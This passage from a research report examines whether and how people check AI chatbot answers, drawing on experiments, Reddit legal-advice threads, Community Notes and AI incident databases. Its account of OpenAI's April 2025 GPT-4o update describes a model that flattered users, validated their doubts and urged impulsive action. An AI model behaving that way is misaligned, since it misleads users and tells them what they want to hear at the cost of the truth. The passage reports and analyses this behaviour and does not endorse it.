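Asking people about checking will probably make them check more. The researchers would therefore need a second, randomly chosen group whose activity they recorded during the month without sending any questions. If the first group opened clearly more sources than the second, its answers would overstate how much people normally check, by roughly the difference between the groups.

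## Experiments: what makes people check, and whether checking helps

Browsing records can show that someone opened a source, but not whether the answer was wrong or whether the source would have revealed the error. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them. Two recent experiments that also tracked checking found that people checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. In one, even people who opened the sources accepted most of the wrong answers.

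### Who checked

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the planted wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

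On each question, about 62% of participants opened at least one other page. About 55% opened an ordinary web page, and between 18% and 25% opened another AI tool or an AI summary. These rates are far higher than those in browsing records and are a poor guide to how often people check in everyday life, because the search button was right below the chatbot, the questions were hard, and participants earned a small bonus. Most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

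Most of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Only 54 did so for some questions but not others. The published model implies that about 90% of the variation it leaves unexplained is between people, and practically none is between questions. Yet when the researchers asked how participants had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. These participants may well be selective in everyday life, where the stakes vary more from question to question.

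Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to open a web page when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion did not predict errors well. It led them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### A friendly chatbot and a wrong answer

The chatbot's answer strongly affected what people chose. Under the model, an average user of the neutral chatbot would answer a question of typical difficulty correctly roughly 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong. Guessing among the four options would be correct 25% of the time.

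The researchers randomly gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which stated the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one.

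Only seven participants mentioned warmth, so Yazan and colleagues think it worked subconsciously. It may have, but the evidence is thin. Warmth's estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large as its effect on agreement with wrong ones, and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. It didn't detectably change how often people checked, or how many questions they got right when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can change without accuracy changing because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong option can still choose another wrong one.

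Another experiment, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's (2025) *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, seems to point the other way. Politeness isn't the same as emojis and enthusiasm, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a general rule about friendly chatbots.

### Why more AI sources went with better answers

Participants who opened more AI pages gave more correct answers, while opening more ordinary web pages made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could therefore be useful. But participants chose their own sources, so those who used more AI tools may have differed in other ways.

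The researchers also separated differences between people from differences within the same person. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more pages than usual. If the pages themselves helped, we would expect some benefit on those questions too. People who opened more pages may instead have been more persistent or read the questions more carefully. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because people may open the most pages on the questions they find hardest, which would hide a benefit.

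Opening more AI pages was also clearly linked to accuracy only when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, there was no detectable link. The extra AI sources may have helped people confirm right answers but not catch wrong ones, as one would expect if different models share errors.

The test was unusually hard for ordinary web search. For each question, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's mistake, so participants who searched could easily find pages that agreed with it. Web search would probably be better at catching an invented reference or a misquoted price.

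The experiment also used only six questions, and some of the answers are open to dispute. Suriname was the correct answer for the country with the most forest per person during the experiment. Guyana overtook it after the researchers had finished collecting data. This didn't affect anyone's score, but somebody who checked the same answer a few months later would have been right to reject it. The question with the lowest accuracy asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers accepted 2009, when France did so, and treated 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access, as wrong, although a careful participant could have found good support for 2000.

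### What source links change

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. They asked participants not to search the web themselves.

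| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Source links | 32% | 27% |
| Both | 23% | 20% |

Links without explanations increased the share of wrong answers that people rejected by 10 percentage points and reduced the share of right answers they rejected by 6. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Real assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links to explanations increased the share of wrong answers rejected from 17% to 23%, so people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

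Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. People checked right and wrong answers at about the same rate, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. If clicking caused the whole difference, it prevented about 17% of the errors participants would otherwise have made. That 17% is the *d* in the cost rule, far below the 80% in the earlier worked example. The true effect could be smaller, because people who click may be more careful in general. Participants who clicked also rejected right answers less often (18% compared with 25%), so there was no sign that checking made people too suspicious.

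People who clicked spent about a minute longer on a question. At £15 an hour, that minute is worth 25p. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and clicking catches 17% of its errors, clicking is worth the time only when an error would cost about £30 or more.

Many people opened a source and still gave the wrong answer, perhaps partly because they had to work out the answer from the page themselves. To find out whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a participant had to find both populations and compare them. Theta's wrong explanation included both figures, about 213 million out of 430 million, alongside the claim that the share was above two-thirds. Across the three wrong explanations that contradicted themselves in this way, people accepted the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when a wrong explanation was consistent. Most people missed these errors, although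 they could have caught them just by reading the answer closely.

The researchers also watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself. Participants answered three questions with its help, then tried again using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Asking the same assistant again seemed to raise people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers, although 16 people are too few to measure this well.

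### Reminders, highlighted words and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a reminder much like those in real products. In the experiment, 400 US adults answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated two quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. Some saw a line beginning "Remember to verify this information". Others saw highlighting on words the model was less certain about when generating them, or got advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

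The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| What the advice included | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 44% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | 62% | 48% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% |

The reminder did best overall, because people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more of both, although the increases for right advice could be due to chance.

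Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, which in this experiment was about half the time. Out of 100 pieces of conflicting advice, highlighting would have led people to reject 9 more wrong ones and 7 more right ones. If only 10 of the 100 were wrong and people reacted the same way, they would reject about 2 more wrong ones and 13 more right ones. A cue that makes people more doubtful in general can therefore look useful in a laboratory but do harm when the AI is usually right, unless accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

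The evidence for the reminder is also limited. Its effect on wrong advice was borderline, and it did not clearly improve judgement on the estimation questions. On those questions, implied answers raised rejection of bad advice from 15% to 43%, if any move towards the advice counts as accepting it, but also raised rejection of good advice from 9% to 33%. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day. The reminder may also have made people think again without making them check, since a logic puzzle can be solved by reasoning alone.

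Other evidence for general warnings is weaker. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't detectably change whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment in the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI, but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements the AI had produced.

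Doubting a particular answer may not be enough either. In another study covered by the review, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors while 77 people used an AI for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. People who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it.

### Telling people where an AI fails

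More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told users what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, which helped them detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three different areas. Some respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues had asked for this kind of information. But such descriptions are harder to write for an assistant that answers questions on any topic.

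There is very little direct evidence on training laypeople to check AI answers. All 18 studies listed by Blanchard and colleagues looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification. The only study they describe as involving training taught management consultants to write prompts. They leave to future research the question of which training helps people recognise risky kinds of answer.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven AI terms, including "hallucination" and "large language model". People who knew more of these terms didn't check more, but they gave more right answers when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found, in which case training should teach people how to weigh sources as well as tell them to look. But people who know these terms may also differ in education or interest, and teaching people the terms probably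 wouldn't have the same effect.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

An assistant could also tell users how sure it is, so they know which answers to check. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." in answers to medical questions. According to Warren and colleagues, this wording affected trust and reliance, but people reacted very differently to small changes in phrasing. Participants could also look things up elsewhere, and Yazan and colleagues report that those who did agreed less blindly with the AI and answered more accurately. But they also report that people with the AI checked less and did worse overall than people without it.

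Warren and colleagues then interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 about how they understood such cues, using mock-ups of a chatbot with labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

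If 85% is the chance that an answer is right, about 15 in 100 such answers will be wrong, so important ones need checking. If the figure describes how closely the answer follows its source, the source may still be wrong. A user who thinks the answer has already been checked has no reason to check it again.

For their experiment, the researchers showed each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The topic was caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot included one of the following:

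- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence
- no cue at all

The type of cue made little difference, accounting for less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings of accuracy, trust and general impression. People reported slightly more trust when they saw simple confidence labels or source icons than when they saw percentages. They rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers, whatever the cue.

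The researchers marked answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. People who saw these cues rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.62. Their average ratings were also 3.77 for answers marked high confidence and 3.62 for those marked low, so the cues influenced them as much as whether the answers were right.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer made a difference to trust or general impression. A person who knows the answer no longer needs a cue, so this result doesn't show that cues are useless when somebody has to decide whether to check. However, trust fell further after answers marked as high confidence than after those marked as low, so the researchers suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators.

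The experiment measured what people thought of an answer and did not record any checking. Participants had no links to open and no decision to make, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show whether rating an answer slightly lower would lead somebody to check it, for example by looking up a drug dose.

A confidence cue can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the cue is accurate. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people got better at this when the researchers made the wording of a model's explanations match its internal confidence. That wording gave people accurate information about each answer, which the randomly assigned labels could not do.

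### Does trust reduce checking?

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside pages, while Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking. To compare the two results, we can convert the first into an approximate correlation. In the published model, an increase of one standard deviation in trust lowers a person's tendency to open ordinary web pages by 2.72 units. Among people with the same trust, that tendency has a standard deviation of 5.33 units. This gives

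−2.72 ÷ √(2.72² + 5.33²) ≈ −.45

The uncertainty in the trust estimate alone gives a range of roughly −.3 to −.6. The table compares this with other results on trust and checking.

| Source | How the researchers measured checking | When they asked about trust | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyae | Self-report | Same survey | .01 |
| Yun and Bickmore | Self-report | Same survey (attitude to AI) | −.13 |
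| Ma and colleagues | Recorded during tasks | After the tasks | −.38 (about −.24 within groups) |
| Yazan and colleagues | Browser log | After the tasks | about −.45 |

The link is stronger in the studies that recorded behaviour, but those studies also asked about trust after people had had a chance to check. Yazan and colleagues call their measure "prior trust", but participants rated it after answering six questions on which the chatbot was wrong half the time. As with the students in Ma and colleagues' study, finding errors by checking may have lowered participants' trust, which would account for some of the −.45.

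Noise in Pyae's single questions probably explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. If both questions had a reliability of .6, as assumed earlier, a correlation of −.45 would appear as about −.27. That is outside the interval for Pyae's full sample, which ended at −.15, but just inside the interval for the screened sample.

The two studies also counted different things as checking. In the experiment, people with more trust were more likely to question the same chatbot again and less likely to consult anything else. Pyae's respondents rated how much they "double-check", which could include both. If trust increases one kind of check and reduces the other, answers to a question that combines them may show no link between trust and checking.

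The experiment also gave everyone the same questions, whereas survey respondents described their own everyday use. Differences in what people ask about can hide an effect of trust. The samples differed too. Many of Pyae's students may have learned to check as part of their studies, while the experiment's participants were 46 on average.

The results also conflict less than the correlations suggest. Most participants in the experiment either opened web pages for every question or never did, which is roughly what we would expect if checking is a habit, as Pyae argues. Trust seems to have been related to which habit they had. I think trust reduces checking with outside sources, but probably by less than −.45 implies.

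### An experiment that could decide it

To find out whether trust changes how people check, researchers would need to raise or lower trust in an experiment. They could first ask laypeople how much they trust chatbots, in general and on particular subjects, and then show them 20 questions with a chatbot's answers, revealing after each one whether the answer was right. The chatbot would be right 19 times for a randomly chosen half of the group and 14 times for the other half, who should end up trusting it less.

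Both halves would then get the same new questions and the same answers, this time with no feedback. The researchers would log every check and count questions to the same chatbot separately from checks that use other AI tools, websites or people. If trust drives checking, the half that had seen more errors should consult outside sources more often. If checking is mostly habit, the two halves should check about equally. Randomly offering a bonus of either 10p or £2 for a right answer would also show how much the stakes affect checking.

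The number of people in such a study would matter more than the number of questions, because someone who checks the first answer will probably check the next five too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who check, the study would need nearly 400 people in each half of the sample. Following them for several weeks, while almost every answer they get is right, would show whether they check less over time. Planting a few harmless errors near the end would show whether the people who still check catch them.

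## Case studies: checks shared with communities, platforms and developers

In the experiments, participants judged a chatbot's answers alone and didn't share what they found. Outside the laboratory, someone who doubts an answer can ask an online forum about it, rate it, or request a public correction. These checks can protect people who didn't check the answer themselves, if the doubt reaches someone who can change what others see.

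### Legal advice on Reddit

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for a real legal matter of their own. The posts date from January 2023 to January 2026 and come from three legal forums and three forums about AI products. In 77% of them, the user had asked AI to draft something, such as a demand letter or a court filing. The researchers also analysed the 5,341 comments that followed.

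The study found independent verification in 17.3% of the accounts, where users had compared models, looked up an authoritative legal source or asked a professional. (This percentage matches 27 of the 156 posts collected before removing three duplicates.) Fifteen accounts, or 9.8%, described comparing models, so more than half of the users who reported independent verification used one of its weaker forms. One of them made the models "argue with each other" to expose errors.

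In 30 threads (19.6%), the user put the AI's advice to the forum while the replies could still affect what they did next. Owens and colleagues call this *distributed counsel*, in which a language model produces the advice, a community of strangers assesses it, and the user decides what to do with it. The term covers somebody who posts an AI-drafted letter and asks whether to send it, but not somebody who shows off the same letter after winning. The 17.3% and the 19.6% can't be added, because the same person may have done both.

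Most accounts mention neither. Owens and colleagues conclude that these users acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them, which goes further than the evidence allows. A tenant who writes about a landlord giving in may not mention spending half an hour on a government website, and nobody asked. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the 17.3% as a minimum.

However, the 19.6% is a minimum only for these 153 accounts. It is almost certainly too high for AI users in general, because the sample came from forums where people go to hear what others think. People who rely on AI but never post about it are missing, and they may check less.

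### What the forums gave back

The legal and technology forums responded very differently. The percentages in the table are shares of the reactions from people, after the researchers excluded bots, spam and moderators' messages.

| | Legal forums | Technology forums |
|---|---|---|
| Average reactions per post | 2.5 | 38.4 |
| Discussed the substance | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |
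| Sceptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Questioned whether the post was genuine | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Off the subject | 9.7% | 33.0% |

The two averages in the first row can't both be right. At those averages, it would take well over 200 posts to produce the reactions the study counts, but the study has 153. The direction of the difference is still clear, because about 95% of the reactions from people were in the technology forums.

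Those forums produced three times as many substantive comments in total (535 against 176), but users have to find them among tangents, congratulations and arguments about whether the story is real. Attention is also uneven, with twenty posts drawing 82.5% of all reactions and the other 133 averaging about seven each.

A comment counts as substantive if it discusses the issue, even if it is wrong. Only 77 of the 4,993 reactions from people were written mainly from a professional's point of view, so a layperson who asks a forum is mostly asking other laypeople. Owens and colleagues showed that distributed counsel exists. They did not test whether the comments were correct, measure how many errors the comments caught, or compare the outcomes of users who consulted a forum with those of users who did not.

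Users reported mostly good outcomes. Owens and colleagues give a ratio of roughly 20 favourable accounts to 1 adverse, but their breakdown by type of opponent implies 53 favourable and 5 adverse, or about 11 to 1. People like to post about winning, and some posts may be disguised advertising.

Even a genuine win is poor evidence that the advice was right. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a lawyer-like letter that cited relevant law. Such a letter can work because of how it looks, and the tenant may conclude that the AI is good at law when they have learned only that this landlord didn't want a fight. Favourable accounts were less common when the opponent had a lawyer (8 of 31) than when the opponent was an individual without one (9 of 18). The numbers are small, but one would expect this difference if lawyers are harder to impress.

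Some errors became apparent only when the user acted on the AI's output. One person nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had invented. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten case citations in a motion. Unlike a forum, a court can punish that error.

Reddit users don't have to reply, and those who do aren't responsible for the result. A good reply helps the person who asked and anyone who later finds the thread. It doesn't reach the company that made the assistant unless somebody there happens to read it, so the assistant may well give the next tenant the same wrong answer.

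### Ratings that change a model

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-down button when they dislike an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways these ratings can affect later answers. During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses to prompts using several reward signals, one of which can come from user ratings, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of response that scores well. Before launching a new version, OpenAI also gives it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use it.

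In April 2025, both routes contributed to a bad decision. While updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

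What followed took less than a week:

- *Thursday 24 April.* The rollout began. OpenAI completed it the next day.
- *The weekend.* OpenAI monitored early use, including feedback from users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, says that users complained the model had become overly obsequious.
- *Late on Sunday 27 April.* OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
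- *Monday 28 April.* OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' judgements therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer, so it couldn't convey users' complaints, which were about how the model had changed. Sycophancy is also unusually easy for laypeople to notice. They can see that an assistant praises everything without knowing any law, but they would need legal knowledge to recognise a wrong notice period.

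For errors of that kind, ratings may push the wrong way even when people's checks work perfectly. Suppose 1,000 people get the same wrong answer about a notice period, and 40 of them check it and discover the mistake. Half of those 40 press thumbs-down. Of the other 960, 5% press thumbs-up because the answer is clear and friendly. The developer then receives 48 ratings in favour of the answer and 20 against. (These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI also scores responses for correctness, which could outweigh the ratings.)

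The 20 people who checked could teach the developer more if it knew that they had checked and what they had found. A thumbs-down alone could just as easily mean that the user disliked the tone. Pyae's proposal for lasting corrections has the same problem.

OpenAI decides how much weight ratings get, and in its account it does not commit to answering the people who give them. It reacted quickly in this case, but by its own choice, and to a fault that a great many people could see at once. It then promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, whereas before it had used its tests for them mainly to track progress. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people tire of, but it will help less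 with errors that users never discover, because those users stay satisfied.

### Community Notes and the rule of agreement

Community Notes lets volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections to other people's posts. They can correct a false AI answer or an AI-made video that somebody has posted, but not what a chatbot tells someone in private, because the notes work only on public posts.

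In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how a reader's doubt can lead to a visible note. They work on Community Notes at the company that runs X.

1. A reader requests a note on a post, or asks X's own AI assistant in public, "@grok is this true?" Both count as signals that the post may be misleading.
2. A volunteer or an AI system writes a short note, usually with a source.
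3. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. If the ratings meet the scheme's rule, X shows the note under the post to everyone.
5. Ratings continue to come in, and the note can disappear again.

The rule in the fourth step is that people who usually disagree must agree that the note is helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula that the algorithm uses to predict each rating:

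predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous this rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm works out this scale from past ratings, and it roughly matches left and right in politics. The note's helpfulness score, i(note), is the support that the other terms can't explain. X shows the note only if this score is high enough.

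Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate note A. Everyone on the left finds it helpful, and nobody on the right does. Note B is different, with 80% of raters on each side finding it helpful. Ranked by overall approval, A wins by 90% to 80%. In a simplified version of the formula, with viewpoints of −1 and +1 and no other adjustments, A scores 0.5 because viewpoint explains the rest of its support, while B scores 0.8.

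The rule filters out most notes. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X ever showed only 10.0% of them. The figures in R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* also work out at just under 10% for September 2025 to March 2026. Volunteers reject very few notes. The great majority stay marked "needs more ratings", either because too few people have rated them or because their support comes from one side. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, so a correct note on a post that few people see has little chance.

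### How much a note achieves

Notes that get a verdict take a median of about six hours to receive it, and the slowest tenth take around 45 hours or more, according to the R Street Institute. These figures exclude the time before anyone writes a note.

To measure the effect of the delay, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023. The study compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a visible note with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes were never shown.

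| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

A note nearly halves how often people share a post, but the ratio of the two repost figures implies that about three-quarters of reposts came before the note appeared. People who saw the post early are also the least likely to see the correction.

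Chuai and colleagues found that X later stopped showing 30.2% of the notes it had displayed, so only 7% of all proposed notes appeared and stayed up. Once a note is visible, people who share its writer's outlook tend to rate it up and those with the opposite outlook tend to rate it down, so it loses the agreement it needs to stay visible. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear.

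Voting on notes is sometimes organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to a Telegram channel to vote the note down, and it lost that status after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

### When AI writes the notes

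X has let AI systems write Community Notes since September 2025, on the principle that only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour between people and AI to produce better notes than either would alone.

AI soon took over much of the writing. It produced 13.9% of the visible notes in the R Street Institute's data, which end in March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. In June, the Community Writer, a single system that X's team runs, wrote 52%. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day rose by 86% in the first year, and that 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note from a human writer.

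AI writers may submit up to 500 notes a day if their recent notes have done well, and far fewer if they haven't. The Community Writer checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it means the first few raters can get a note deleted.

The developers trained the system on what raters had previously found helpful, which resembles the method that went wrong with GPT-4o. The rule of agreement offers some protection, because a note that pleases only one side will fail, but less against a mistake that both sides find plausible. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI wrote any notes.

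Volunteers seem to like the AI notes. In the R Street Institute's data, X showed 18.0% of them and 8.9% of human notes. But much of that gap may come from the choice of posts, because AI writers can work only on posts that enough users have already flagged. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, which is twice the usual share for human notes.

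The AI notes did worse there partly because they arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and they also got better individual ratings from people on the left, on the right and in between. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. In the R Street Institute's data, the most common complaint about unhelpful AI notes was that the post didn't need one, often because it was a joke.

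Over a million people have signed up as contributors, and X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check whether it follows its own rule. Few channels are as open, but volunteers don't have to answer requests, and the author of a false post doesn't have to change it. If the post contains a chatbot's wrong answer, the note warns the post's readers but doesn't change the chatbot.

### Public databases of AI incidents

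The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong in each accident so that the industry can learn from it. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review it, give the incident a number and file other published reports of the same event under that number.

A user's doubt usually has to become a news story before it enters the database. Somebody suffers harm from a wrong answer, a journalist writes about it, a reader or editor submits the article, and an editor accepts it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 seven submitter names accounted for more than 70% of the database's 657 incidents. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people. But Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From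 Incidents to Insights*, found that the most active submitters were current or former editors, and that most others had submitted a single report.

The editors add to the database steadily. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new incidents for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. During the first period, Atherton was searching news and fact-checking sites in South-Eastern Europe for cases the database had missed. The totals depend on where the editors look as well as on how often AI fails, and they are far smaller than the number of errors that users report in surveys.

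The database accepts near misses, but it rarely includes errors that users catch in time, because few newspapers would report that somebody looked up a notice period and found that a chatbot had got it wrong. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws its entries from news articles and uses AI to classify them. One entry from November 2026 concerns a University of Chicago law professor whose lecture notes Claude accidentally deleted. News outlets would probably not have covered a student who lost an essay the same way.

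Developers have no duty to respond to an entry. The database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong, as they often do after security failures. By March 2025, the database held 962 incidents, 48 of which had at least one report tagged as a response. Richards and colleagues read all 163 of these reports and found that only five were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. Most of the others recorded what victims, schools or politicians had said, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist, which often blamed somebody else.

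The five official statements expressed an intention to improve, but did not explain what the company had learned or what it would do differently. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that a company's response depends on who is harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. When a later Microsoft system harmed an organisation, the company opened a formal investigation within a month.

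## Whether routine checking meets the definitions of governance

Routine checking can govern what a user believes and does. Most definitions of governance require an attempt to change somebody else's behaviour, so by those definitions checking alone does not govern the assistant or the company behind it. Checking and then reporting an error comes closer to governance because the report is such an attempt, but the company can ignore it.

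An invented case helps to tell the definitions apart. A user asks an assistant how many tablets of a painkiller an adult can take in a day, and the assistant answers eight. The user reads the packet leaflet, which gives a maximum of six, takes no more than six, and tells nobody. Private checks are rarely more successful than this, because the user chose a reliable source, understood it and avoided harm.

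### Governing one's own beliefs

In Pyae's sense of "epistemic governance", this user governs their own beliefs well, provided the check is habitual. People use the word similarly when they talk about governing their temper. Accountability normally means answering to somebody else, but Bovens (2005), a scholar of public administration, allows that a person may answer to God or to their own conscience. A user who feels that they ought to check could likewise answer to themselves for what they believe.

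But Pyae also writes that users govern the chatbot's *outputs*, which is a bigger claim. Checking an answer doesn't change it, so the next person to ask may still get the answer "eight". Pyae writes that meaningful control requires interventions to have visible and lasting effects, so the claim is much easier to defend when it is only about beliefs.

Sociologists used the phrase "epistemic governance" before Pyae, in a different sense. Alasuutari and Qadir (2014), in *Episteemiline valitsetus* (Estonian for "epistemic governance"), study how people who want to change public policy work on others' ideas of what the world is, who "we" are and what is desirable. *Epistemic Governance in the Context of Crisis* uses the phrase for the processes that shape collective perceptions. In this older sense, governing means influencing other people's beliefs, whereas Pyae's user works on their own. The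 older sense fits a company that decides how its assistant describes a medicine or an election to millions of people far better than it fits somebody reading a leaflet. A sociologist could easily expect Pyae's paper, from its title, to be about such a company.

### Controlling somebody else

This report's working test for governance comes from Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's 2001 book *The Government of Risk*, which divides control into setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. A thermostat has all three parts: a target temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns the heating on when the room is too cold. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) points out that the book covers regulation in practice as well as on paper, and a standard alone is only the part on paper.

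The painkiller check fully passes this test for the user's own behaviour but fails it for the company's. The user takes the leaflet as the standard, gets information by comparing the assistant's answer with it, and takes six tablets instead of eight. The company never adopted the leaflet as its standard, though it would struggle to object to it. It also doesn't learn what the user found, and the assistant goes on answering as before.

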